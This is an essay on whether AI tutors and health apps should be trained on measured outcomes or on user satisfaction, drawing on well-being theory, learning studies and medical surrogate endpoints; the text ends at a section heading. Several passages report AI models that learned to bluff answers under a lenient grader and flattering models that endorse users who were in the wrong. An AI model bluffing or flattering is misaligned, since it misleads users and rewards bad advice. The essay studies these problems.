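# Training AI systems for health and learning outcomes, and the paternalism objection

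## What an outcome target is and how it differs from satisfaction

An outcome target is a measured result in a person's life that a developer trains or selects an AI system to improve. In education it is usually a test score. In health it may be a blood sugar reading, body weight, or the number of prescribed pills a patient takes. Developers have instead trained most of today's chatbots on people's judgments about which of two answers they prefer. Developers who target outcomes take on obligations that preference training mostly let them put off. They have to say what the measured result stands for, show that the system improves it, and answer the objection that this is paternalism, which roughly means acting for a person's good in place of that person's own judgment.

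Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for the answer to a homework problem the night before it is due. A tutor trained on users' ratings will probably give her a worked solution, and she will probably rate it well. If the developer instead trained the tutor on how well students solve new problems on their own a week later, it would be more likely to ask how far she got and leave the last steps to her, and she may well be annoyed.

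Language models, the systems behind chatbots, ordinarily behave like the first tutor. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why they make poor teachers. The text they first learn from mostly goes from question to answer. Later training rewards immediate helpfulness, so a model earns less reward when it withholds something or asks a question whose point emerges several turns later. The second tutor is harder to build than the story suggests. Macina and colleagues rewarded one version for how much better a simulated student then did on a new problem, with no penalty for giving answers away. It still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, which neither raised nor lowered its score.

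### Satisfaction, engagement and outcome

A developer could measure several things in this story. The student's thumbs-up at ten past eleven is her rating of the interaction, and a developer who trains on such ratings has a satisfaction target. Whether she opens the tutor again the next day and how long she stays measure use, and a developer who trains on those has an engagement target. Her unaided score the following week is an outcome.

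Engagement differs from satisfaction, though the two are often grouped together. A person can keep using something that annoys them, or be delighted with something they need only once. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI companies to offer a mode built around long-term well-being, points out that a system trained to retain users is rewarded for keeping them talking, even if they would be better off using it less. For example, an effective tutor may lose a student who has learned the material and no longer needs help.

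Users' self-reports can measure outcomes as well as satisfaction. Clinical researchers have long relied on patient-reported outcome measures, which are questionnaires in which patients describe their own condition. Lalumera (2025), in *Health, Well-Being, and Quality of Life*, describes one of the most widely used, the SF-36, which has thirty-six questions and takes about ten minutes. One item asks how often in the past four weeks the respondent felt full of energy. If a developer trained a health app to raise SF-36 scores, the target would be an outcome even though it consisted entirely of self-reports, because patients would be describing their lives rather than rating the app.

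Some outcomes are hard to distinguish from satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues would like to reward reduced regret, among other long-horizon outcomes, but regret over having followed an assistant's advice looks a lot like a delayed rating of the conversation.

### How a reward shapes a model

Whichever target a developer picks, it enters training as a number called the reward. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the better-rewarded ones more likely, repeating this cycle many times. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains why people seldom supply the number directly. Human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent, and the same person may score the same answer differently depending on their mood. So developers use human feedback to train a second model to predict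 what people would prefer, and that model assigns the rewards. Only differences between rewards matter, so people can say which answer is better without agreeing on a scale.

In a small experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model answers short factual questions or says "I don't know". It earns 1 if a grader accepts the answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for admitting ignorance. An answer with probability *p* of acceptance earns *p* on average, so answering scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above one half. With a perfectly accurate grader, the model does best by answering only when it is more likely right than wrong. But one of the graders, itself a language model, accepted 70 to 80% of the answers it saw before training began, many of them false. An average answer therefore earned 0.7 to 0.8 from that grader, compared with 0.5 for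 "I don't know", and the models trained on it learned to answer everything, although nobody had instructed them to bluff.

A student rating answers the night before a deadline is also a grader, and she accepts finished solutions. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) presents a method for fitting a tutor's style to each student's choices, but acknowledges in its ethics statement that the style students prefer may not be the one that best supports learning.

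Replacing a student's rating with a later test score changes both what is measured and when the result arrives. The delay creates a practical difficulty because a rating can follow every message, but a test score comes once, after many messages, and someone has to work out which of them contributed to it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, says that frequent rewards are easy to learn from and easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but are noisy and depend on the simulated students that most researchers use in place of real ones. Even a tutor described as trained for learning may never have been trained on delayed test scores. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), which trained a tutor on a simulated student's success after the conversation, acknowledges this limit of its own reward and says that a delayed test on new problems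 is needed to know whether someone has truly learned a topic.

### What is good for the student

Any reason to prefer the score to the thumbs-up depends on some view of what is good for the student. Philosophers call this her well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Money is good for people because of what it buys, so it is not part of well-being in this sense.

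Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted the answers into three families, and the sorting is now standard, as even *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against it, acknowledges. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them, and knowledge is among the usual entries. (*Positive Alignment* (2026), which sets out theories of well-being as guides for AI design, adds perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. Others treat perfectionism as one explanation of why things belong on the list.)

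Each of these theories can favour the tutor that holds back, so the deadline case does not decide between them. A hedonist can weigh the student's relief tonight against her panic in next month's exam. A desire theorist has to ask which desire counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an adolescent whose mother forbids a trip to a nightclub and who, in a rage, wants to shoot himself to spite her. If satisfying his present desire made his life go better, shooting himself would be good for him. Desire theorists avoid that conclusion by counting desires over a whole life and giving priority to those about its overall shape. By that standard, the student's wish to become an engineer can outweigh her wish for the answer to problem four.

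A developer may also argue that the student *would* want the harder lesson if she understood its value. But on a desire theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a benefit requires a desire that the person actually has. Someone who claims to benefit the student by giving her what she doesn't want, but would want if she were better informed, has adopted an objective-list theory and is using her hypothetical desires as evidence of what belongs on the list.

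The theories disagree about a different student, who is taking a compulsory statistics course, dislikes it, wants nothing from it and will never use it. The tutor raises her score, and she does understand statistics better. Hedonists and desire theorists would say this doesn't benefit her, while objective-list theorists would say it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems themselves could have welfare, points out an odd consequence of the objective-list theory, which is that something could make your life go better even if it left you "utterly cold and uninterested". Some philosophers try to avoid this consequence with a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits a person in its own right but only if she also enjoys it or wants it, so the statistics student gains nothing on that theory either.

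### The experience requirement

The hedonist's verdict on the statistics student rests on the experience requirement, the more general principle that nothing affects how well your life goes unless it affects your experience. Philosophers who think conscious states can be valuable for reasons other than their pleasantness can accept this principle without being hedonists. If the principle is true, a non-experiential outcome, which a person can have without feeling any different, can make a life better only through what the person later feels.

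The standard test is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value for the rest of your life, without ever breaking down. It would feel to you as if you were writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and you would not know you were on the machine. If the experience requirement is true, a life on the machine is exactly as good for you as a real life that feels the same. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, because we want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

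The experience machine is weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once assumed. A hedonist can reply that people who care about activities for their own sake get more pleasure from them, so we should expect to dislike the machine even if only pleasure matters. *How To Use the Experience Machine* (Lin 2016) argues that the case gives some reason to reject hedonism without decisively ruling it out. Because fear and habit affect whether you would plug in, Lin recommends instead comparing two lives that feel identical from the inside and asking whether one is better for the person living it.

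The comparison fits tutoring fairly well. Suppose two students finish a course feeling equally sure that they understood it, but one of them has learned a plausible muddle and never finds out, because she is never examined on the material and never has to use it. Many people will judge that the student who did understand has something good that the other lacks. Anyone who accepts the experience requirement has to say that their lives are equally good in this respect. That conclusion is counterintuitive, but it would be rash to base a product on the intuition against it. A developer does not have to, as distinguishing the senses of "objective" will show.

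### What "objective" can mean

People who call outcome targets objective and satisfaction targets subjective conflate at least three claims. The first is that someone other than the user, or an instrument, measures the outcome. The second is that the outcome is not an experience. The third, which objective-list theorists make, is that the outcome is good for the person whatever their attitude to it.

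Blood pressure has the first two features, since a cuff measures it and most people cannot feel it, but this does not show that it has the third. A hedonist could train an app to lower blood pressure purely as a means to good experiences, because strokes hurt and end lives that would otherwise have contained more pleasure. So choosing a health measure as the target does not commit a developer to an objective-list theory, and refuting such theories does not refute the developer. Conversely, an objective-list theorist might train a tutor on ratings, reasoning that students learn nothing from a tutor they have stopped using.

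Pain is nearly the reverse. It consists in experience, and the patient's own report is usually the best measure of it. Yet a hedonist will say that relief from pain is good even for a stoic who claims to be indifferent to it. This is why hedonism can look like an objective list with one item. (The contrast blurs if pleasure is defined as whatever experience a person wants to continue, since the person's attitude then enters into the definition.)

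An outcome can be non-experiential and have none of the other features on the list. For example, a man might teach himself Italian and keep his own record of the conversations he can follow. He wants to speak Italian, which is different from wanting the feeling of speaking it, and nobody else measures his progress. On a desire theory, his progress is good for him because he wants it, and it would stop being good for him if he stopped wanting it.

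These distinctions matter for the objections developers will face. Better measurement may help if the worry is that users misreport, but it won't resolve the concern that a developer is imposing values on people who do not share them.

### From the measure to the life

An outcome target is worth hitting only if the measure tracks an underlying good and that good contributes to the person's well-being. The student's score on unseen problems has to reflect her grasp of the method, and that grasp has to make her life go better. There are more steps for a patient on blood pressure tablets, because taking the pills has to lower the patient's blood pressure, which has to improve health, which in turn has to improve well-being.

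The first connection depends on whether the measure is a fair proxy, a quantity that stands in for a good that is harder to measure. Lalumera reports that people in hospital with fractures can score lower on the SF-36 than people with leukaemia. The questionnaire asks about climbing stairs and getting dressed, and a broken leg interferes with both immediately, while leukaemia may not at first. Optimization makes the proxy even less reliable, because a system may find ways to raise the measure without improving the underlying good.

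Health and knowledge come between what an AI system does and the user's well-being. Philosophers dispute how they are connected to well-being, and in particular whether being healthy is part of a life going well or something that helps it go well. On the first view, a developer who has shown that the tutor produces knowledge or the app produces health needs no further evidence of benefit, though something else may outweigh that benefit. On the second view, the developer has shown only part of the case, because what the health or knowledge then does for this person is a further empirical question.

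Many philosophers take the first view of health. Schroeder (2015), in *Health, Disability, and Well-Being*, names several who count it as a constituent of well-being, and notes that others think desire theories face a serious objection because they give health no value of its own. Schramme (2020), in *Health as wellbeing and health as asset*, combines both views, treating health as an element of well-being and as an asset that helps people get an education, a job or a long life.

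Schroeder, who sets the constituent theories aside, argues that the connection between health and well-being is looser than most people think. Ill health harms us mainly by causing pain and by limiting what we can do. Pain is bad on almost any theory, but losing an ability lowers well-being only if the person cannot replace it with something equally valuable. People often can. Someone who can no longer play football, for example, may find wheelchair basketball just as absorbing. Death is the exception, because it makes substitution impossible. Many people with deafness, paraplegia or kidney disease report surprisingly high well-being, in some studies about as high as people in full health report. These studies mostly measure felt happiness, as Schroeder acknowledges, so they should persuade a hedonist much more than someone who thinks well-being includes things a person may not feel.

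The philosopher Daniel Hausman draws a different conclusion from the same facts. In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (2012), he argues that health matters for more than its effect on well-being. He is replying to John Broome, who holds that the value of health is its contribution to well-being. Because that contribution varies with circumstances (asthma is less bad for someone in good housing), Broome thinks that those who measure the harm done by disease should measure lost well-being instead of lost health. Hausman replies that as people adapt to paraplegia, their well-being recovers, while their physical health stays much the same. If well-being were the measure, we would have to say either that paraplegia is no significant disability for those who adapt, or that people with paraplegia cannot live excellent lives. Both are false. For Hausman, health also matters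 for what it lets people do, including things that do them no good. A young man too ill to help defend his country against an invasion may be better off because of his illness and still have lost something he cared about deeply.

On Hausman's account, health is valuable largely as a means to activities and projects, whether or not those make a person better off. In *Valuing health properly*, Hausman (2008) proposes valuing a state of health by the range of activities it permits. In *Valuing health*, Hausman (2010) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A private valuation is based on the goals an individual has already chosen, so it gives a stiff knee much more weight for a mountain guide than for a desk worker. A public valuation is based on the whole range of activities that matter, and gives the knee the same weight in both cases.

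Hausman wrote about how to allocate public health resources, where the public valuation has obvious attractions, and the argument applies to a health app with a single user only by analogy. The analogy is still uncomfortable for developers, because an app that sets everyone the same target for weight loss or steps applies something like the public valuation to each user, even though most such apps advertise that they serve the user's own goals. Similarly, algebra keeps many careers open, which is a good reason for a school to teach it to everyone but a weaker reason for a tutor to insist on it with an adult who has already chosen a career that doesn't require it.

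## The case for outcome targets: when being pleased and being helped come apart

People often cannot tell at the time whether they are learning or getting healthier. A system trained on their ratings will therefore learn to seem helpful whether or not it helps. So a developer who wants to help people has to train on something other than their ratings, even if the developer worries that an AI tutor will force algebra on people who have no use for it.

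The argument could fail if people judge their own progress better than assumed, or if training does not amplify the mistakes they do make. Showing that ratings are a poor guide also does not show that anything else is a better one, so the last step needs separate support.

### Whether students can tell that they are learning

The best-known evidence that people often can't tell how much they have learned comes from physics teaching at Harvard. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors with active instruction, in which students spend much of the class working on problems themselves. Each student took one class of each kind, in random order. The content and handouts were identical, and the instructor did not promote either method. Students learned more in the active class but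 thought they had learned more in the lecture.

The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* gives some of the survey statements. After the lecture, students agreed more strongly with both "I enjoyed this lecture" and "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", but only the second judgment was mistaken. A developer therefore can't fix a satisfaction target just by changing the question from "did you like this?" to "did this help you learn?" The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester with the same result, though only about 150 students took part, all at one very selective university.

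Medical students gave the opposite answer in a randomized trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. Like the Harvard students, they experienced both methods, but they felt they had learned more in the active session, on all four survey questions and on both days. One explanation the paper offers is that they were more practised learners, since all of them had finished a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school. By contrast, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. That fits the Harvard pattern, but survey answers alone cannot show that the less satisfied students were mistaken.

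The most likely interpretation is that beginners misjudge their learning more than practised students do. That is still a problem for ratings of a tutor, because most people who use a tutor are beginners at what it teaches.

### Help that makes practice go well

A student who judges a tutor by how well practice is going can be badly misled. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The experiment ran in autumn 2023 over four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model instructed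 to give hints and withhold the answer. The students then took a test without any AI.

During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the test, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that the GPT Tutor students did about as well as those who had practised alone. Judging by practice scores would therefore have favoured both AI tools over practising alone, though neither measurably improved test results.

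Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured how often people gave up as well as how often they got answers wrong. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. About half the participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had loaded each problem and its solution into the assistant, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

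| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and a weak student with GPT-5 could solve three by asking it for the answers. The control group lost 43 people and the AI group lost 6, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a pretest taken without AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, then removed it, so that both groups lost a sidebar. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still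 statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they then solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less inclined to make an effort. The test also came immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

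The Turkish and American results show that help can improve everything a student sees during the session while leaving her worse off afterwards. Neither set of results directly concerns ratings, but the Harvard students' responses suggest that her rating would reflect the session rather than what followed.

### Twenty-seven thousand students in one Chinese county

In 2026 the press reported a much larger finding, that AI had raised Chinese students' homework scores and cut their exam scores by a fifth. The finding comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a working paper by the economists Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026). They had thirty months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in a county in central China, and a June 2025 survey in which the students gave the month they first used AI.

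Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the economists compared the change in each adopter's scores, from the month before first use to later months, with the change over the same months among students who never used AI. They scaled scores so that 100 was the average for students not using AI. About six months after first use, adopters' homework scores had risen to around 118, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen to about 80. Students who never used AI stayed near 100 throughout, so the estimated effect of AI on exam scores is the whole 20-point fall.

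That inference is sound only if the adopters would otherwise have carried on like the never-users. The two groups' scores were almost indistinguishable and moved together before adoption, which is encouraging, but something else could still have changed in the month a student started. A boy who loses interest in school might begin outsourcing his homework and stop revising at the same time, and the comparison would attribute the effects of both to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls this large almost never happen without AI. Only five students in the sample had one while not using it, even though most students, presumably including most of those who had lost interest in school, had not yet started using it in 2022 and 2023. This makes it hard to believe that AI had nothing to do with the fall, though an observational study can't give as much assurance as random assignment would.

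The falls of 18% and 24% on the college and high-school entrance exams are estimates only for students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Across all users who sat those exams in June 2025, the average fall was about 7% on each, and the economists acknowledge that their method is weaker there because they see each student's entrance results only once or twice. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* also reports losses of about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. Heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison over time.

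The losses fell mainly on the roughly 80% of users whose homework was suspiciously fast and good. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Blake Richards, a Google researcher, concluded from this that AI isn't really the problem, since students who use it do at least as well once you control for study time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, objects that controlling for study time erases the main finding. That seems right, because AI use itself reduced the time students spent on homework. According to figures Strömberg provided for the essay, only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes or more on their homework, each in a single month, so there is almost no evidence about very studious users.

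These students may have been able to tell what was happening, since they sat exams every month and saw the results. In the United States, according to a survey described in Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), the share of young people worried that AI harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% in ten months, while the share using it for homework rose from 48% to 62%. Some students evidently suspect that they are learning less and carry on, perhaps because the homework is due tomorrow or because their classmates are doing the same. A tutor trained on their ratings would keep handing over answers whether or not they knew they were learning less. But students who knowingly made that trade-off would have a different complaint against a developer who overruled them than students who were fooled, and the argument for outcome targets is simpler for those who were fooled.

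### Satisfied patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the study people usually cite for medicine. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults to compare satisfaction with care in one year with health spending in the next, and it tracked deaths in a large subsample for an average of almost four years. The Hospitalist reported that, compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, spent 9% more and had a 26% greater risk of dying.

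In Medical Economics, Fenton suggested that satisfied patients may be getting more unnecessary care, which pleases them and exposes them to risk without improving their health. If so, doctors who aim at satisfaction are doing roughly what the argument predicts an AI system would do. But illness could also explain the findings, because seriously ill people see more of their doctors, may come to value them more, and are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for chronic disease and general health, and when they left out the sickest patients, the links between satisfaction and both hospital use and spending hardly changed. Still, a survey measures illness only roughly, and ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, concluded that we don't really know how satisfaction relates to other aspects of good care.

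Other researchers have found the opposite association. Glickman and colleagues reported in 2010 that American hospitals with more satisfied heart-attack patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had lower death rates among those patients. Doyle, Lennox and Bell reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and mostly found that better patient experience went with safer and more effective care. Patients may well notice some kinds of good care, such as prompt treatment and clear explanations, but be unable to judge others, such as whether a scan was necessary. The medical evidence gives a developer a reason to compare satisfaction with health outcomes, but it doesn't support a general rule that pleasing patients harms them.

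### Flattery and advice

The evidence so far has mostly concerned whether people judge well. The argument also requires that training exploits their misjudgments, and the best evidence on this concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on requests for advice and found that they endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in about half of 2,000 online posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

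They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives, over eight exchanges, with a model set up to either endorse or disapprove of their behaviour. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15% higher. Many described a flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

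A difference of that size is enough to affect training, much as the grader's leniency affected the models in the bluffing experiment. Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing. They did not train any model on ratings, so this is an inference, although the mechanism is well understood.

The experiments had no neutral model, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval rather than enjoying praise. The harm is also mostly to people other than the user. An apology may do more for the friend who receives it than for the user who makes it, and a user who never apologises might be content. For a developer, then, the findings are strong evidence that ratings reward bad advice, but weaker evidence that the advice makes the user's own life worse.

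*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened in users' own lives. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British people to talk with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. Even for high-stakes advice, the figure was above 60%.

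Their well-being had not improved more than that of people who chatted about hobbies. It was slightly lower immediately after the conversation, and the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice were more likely to say it had made them feel better, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user helped a little, but not enough to do better than the hobby chat.

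This result counts against the idea that being influential is the same as being useful, but it supports outcome targets less than it first appears to. The well-being scores came from questionnaires, so the trial compares people's later accounts of their lives with their behaviour, and gives no reason to distrust self-reports in general. The trial also had no group without a conversation, so we can't tell whether both kinds of chat helped. A developer who wanted to train GPT-4o on well-being three weeks later would have had very little difference to train on, because the versions in the trial produced nearly the same scores. The share of people who followed the advice would have been a clear, measurable result in people's lives, but raising it might have done them no good.

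### What could take the place of ratings

If user ratings are unreliable, a developer could ask experts to judge a model's answers instead of measuring outcomes such as test scores or blood pressure. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice above the most popular advice on Reddit, and preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. But in the British trial, GPT-4o's advice had no detectable lasting benefit. Although the two studies don't contradict each other, because they addressed different questions, expert approval of an answer doesn't measure how it affects the person who receives it.

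The health economists Bundorf and Polyakova (2024) point out in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 3* that choosing a treatment requires predicting what each option will lead to and judging how much the patient values each result. Systems that recommend whatever satisfied similar people assume that those people chose well, and there is plenty of evidence that people often don't. But systems that give expert advice impose the experts' preferences on everybody. An outcome target has the same problem if the outcome involves a trade-off. A patient may reasonably accept higher blood pressure to stop taking a drug that makes her dizzy, and a system that measured only blood pressure would count this as a failure.

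A developer can also keep the training as it is and change the instructions. GPT Tutor was not trained on test scores, but its hints removed most of the harm that GPT Base did. Without the test, the researchers would have seen only that both tools greatly improved students' performance during practice. Liu and colleagues are sceptical of such fixes, which they call "band-aids", because students can always turn to an assistant that just gives the answer. But students can just as easily leave a tutor trained on learning for that assistant.

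### What ratings are still good for

Defenders of satisfaction targets can accept most of the evidence so far and still object to giving them up, on the grounds that satisfaction is evidence of benefits no test captures. A good physics teacher may leave students curious about physics, and a doctor who listens does a frightened patient some good even if no measurement changes. This is a strong argument against optimizing a test score and ignoring everything else. It is a weaker defence of the ratings people actually give, because a thumbs-up mixes curiosity, relief and gratitude with the pleasure of having finished the homework, and a developer can't tell from the rating how much each contributed.

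Ratings are also cheap to collect and available immediately. In the Chinese data, the full loss took about six months to appear on monthly exams and about two years on entrance exams. A developer who waited that long for every result would be improving a model that people had stopped using. Fast ratings help when they agree with later outcomes, but when they disagree, as with GPT Base, they lead the developer to the wrong tutor sooner. A short unaided test at the end of a session offers a middle course, and would have revealed the problem with GPT Base within the experiment's four sessions.

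The remaining reply is that displeasure makes people quit. The Harvard researchers warned that the gap between felt and actual learning could damage students' motivation, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*. They discussed what instructors can do early in a course to improve students' response. Students can also discover the value of active classes over a semester, so the dissatisfaction may be temporary. That helps a physics professor more than an app, because users can quit an app more easily than students can quit a course. However, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had asked for hints skipped only 5% of the later problems, while those who had asked for answers skipped 13%. The first group had chosen to work with hints, but there is no sign that doing so put them off.

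### Replacing satisfaction or adding to it

The evidence is strongest for teaching, particularly where a system can give students the solution. Two sets of randomized experiments and a large observational study found that such help can improve students' work while leaving them less able to do it unaided. Based on the Harvard experiment, many students would probably rate that help highly anyway. Developers should therefore not rely on ratings to show that a tutor teaches, and if ratings and unaided performance conflict, they should use unaided performance to choose which version students get.

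These studies show that a developer needs to measure outcomes to judge a tutor, but not that it should train the tutor on test scores. None of the researchers trained one system on ratings and another on outcomes and compared the results, which is the experiment that would settle the question. Meanwhile, a developer can use outcomes to evaluate a tutor without changing the reward it is trained on.

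Rewarding personal advice for immediate approval alone favours flattery, which is a good reason to stop. It is much less clear what to reward instead. Asking people again some weeks later is an improvement, but the British trial suggests that their answers may barely distinguish one adviser from another. In medicine, satisfaction sometimes accompanies better care and sometimes may not. The evidence there supports measuring health alongside satisfaction, but not going further.

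In all three areas, ratings are still useful for showing when a system is confusing, insulting or so tiresome that people will leave, which outcome measures do badly. A developer could, for instance, set a minimum for how well students must perform without the tutor after using it, and then use their ratings to choose among the versions that meet it.

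## How outcome measures fail when they are optimized

A minimum score protects students only if the test still measures what they know after a developer has trained a tutor to raise scores. Some measures are poor proxies from the start, which a proper check before training would reveal. Others become poor proxies only when a developer tries to raise them, and no check beforehand can rule this out.

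### Measures that were poor proxies from the start

Medical researchers have long experience of choosing the wrong measure. Patients care about how they feel, what they can do and how long they live. But as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, trials that measure these things directly need many patients, long follow-up and a lot of money. So researchers often measure something intermediate, such as blood pressure, and call it a surrogate endpoint when they use it in place of the result patients care about.

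The standard warning about surrogate endpoints is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Many people who have had a heart attack get extra heartbeats, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and CAST tested whether suppressing them saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, 1,498 people with at least six extra beats an hour took part in the comparison of encainide and flecainide, two of these drugs, with a placebo. The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats one of the trial drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate measure treatment had worked for everyone in the trial before it began.

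Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped both drugs early because of the deaths and could not explain how the drugs caused them.

The extra beats looked like a good target because they predicted death. But a sign of a damaged heart can predict death without causing it, and a drug can remove the sign while doing harm in some other way. A developer who trains an app to lower blood pressure has stronger evidence for that target, because trials have shown that lowering it with established drugs prevents strokes, though those trials don't cover every other method the app might discover. The 2026 review also warns against overgeneralizing from CAST, since doctors later applied its result to patients with quite different heart conditions, which the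 trial had not studied.

A measure can also be a reasonable proxy on average but a bad one for particular groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each person's care would cost the following year. Costs are easy to measure from insurance records, and care for sicker people generally costs more.

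The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to cost roughly the same, so the algorithm was fair as a prediction of costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care, so the algorithm ranked them as less in need. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The manufacturer had left race out of the data, but this did not remove the bias, and even a perfect forecast of costs would have had the same bias.

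Obermeyer and colleagues give three before-and-after comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

| What changed | What it was measured by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation, sicker Black patients replaced healthier White ones until those at the threshold were equally ill | Black share of patients automatically put forward | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| The researchers trained one new model on costs and another on chronic conditions | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% |
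| The manufacturer's model predicted a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone | Extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores | 48,772 | 7,758 |

Only the last row describes a correction tried with the manufacturer, using its national data on 3.7 million patients. The correction removed 84% of the bias without changing the other data or the training method.

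Doctors made the final decision for many of these patients, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the people with the worst predicted health at each score. This is evidence against relying on human reviewers to catch a badly chosen measure.

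A count of diagnosed chronic conditions is also an imperfect proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on whether a doctor has made a diagnosis, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

Nobody had gamed either measure. Patients, for example, had not run up medical bills to get a nurse. Researchers found both faults by comparing each measure with the good it was meant to represent. One comparison required a randomized trial, CAST, but for the other, Obermeyer and colleagues mostly used records the hospital already held.

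### Why a good proxy can stop being one

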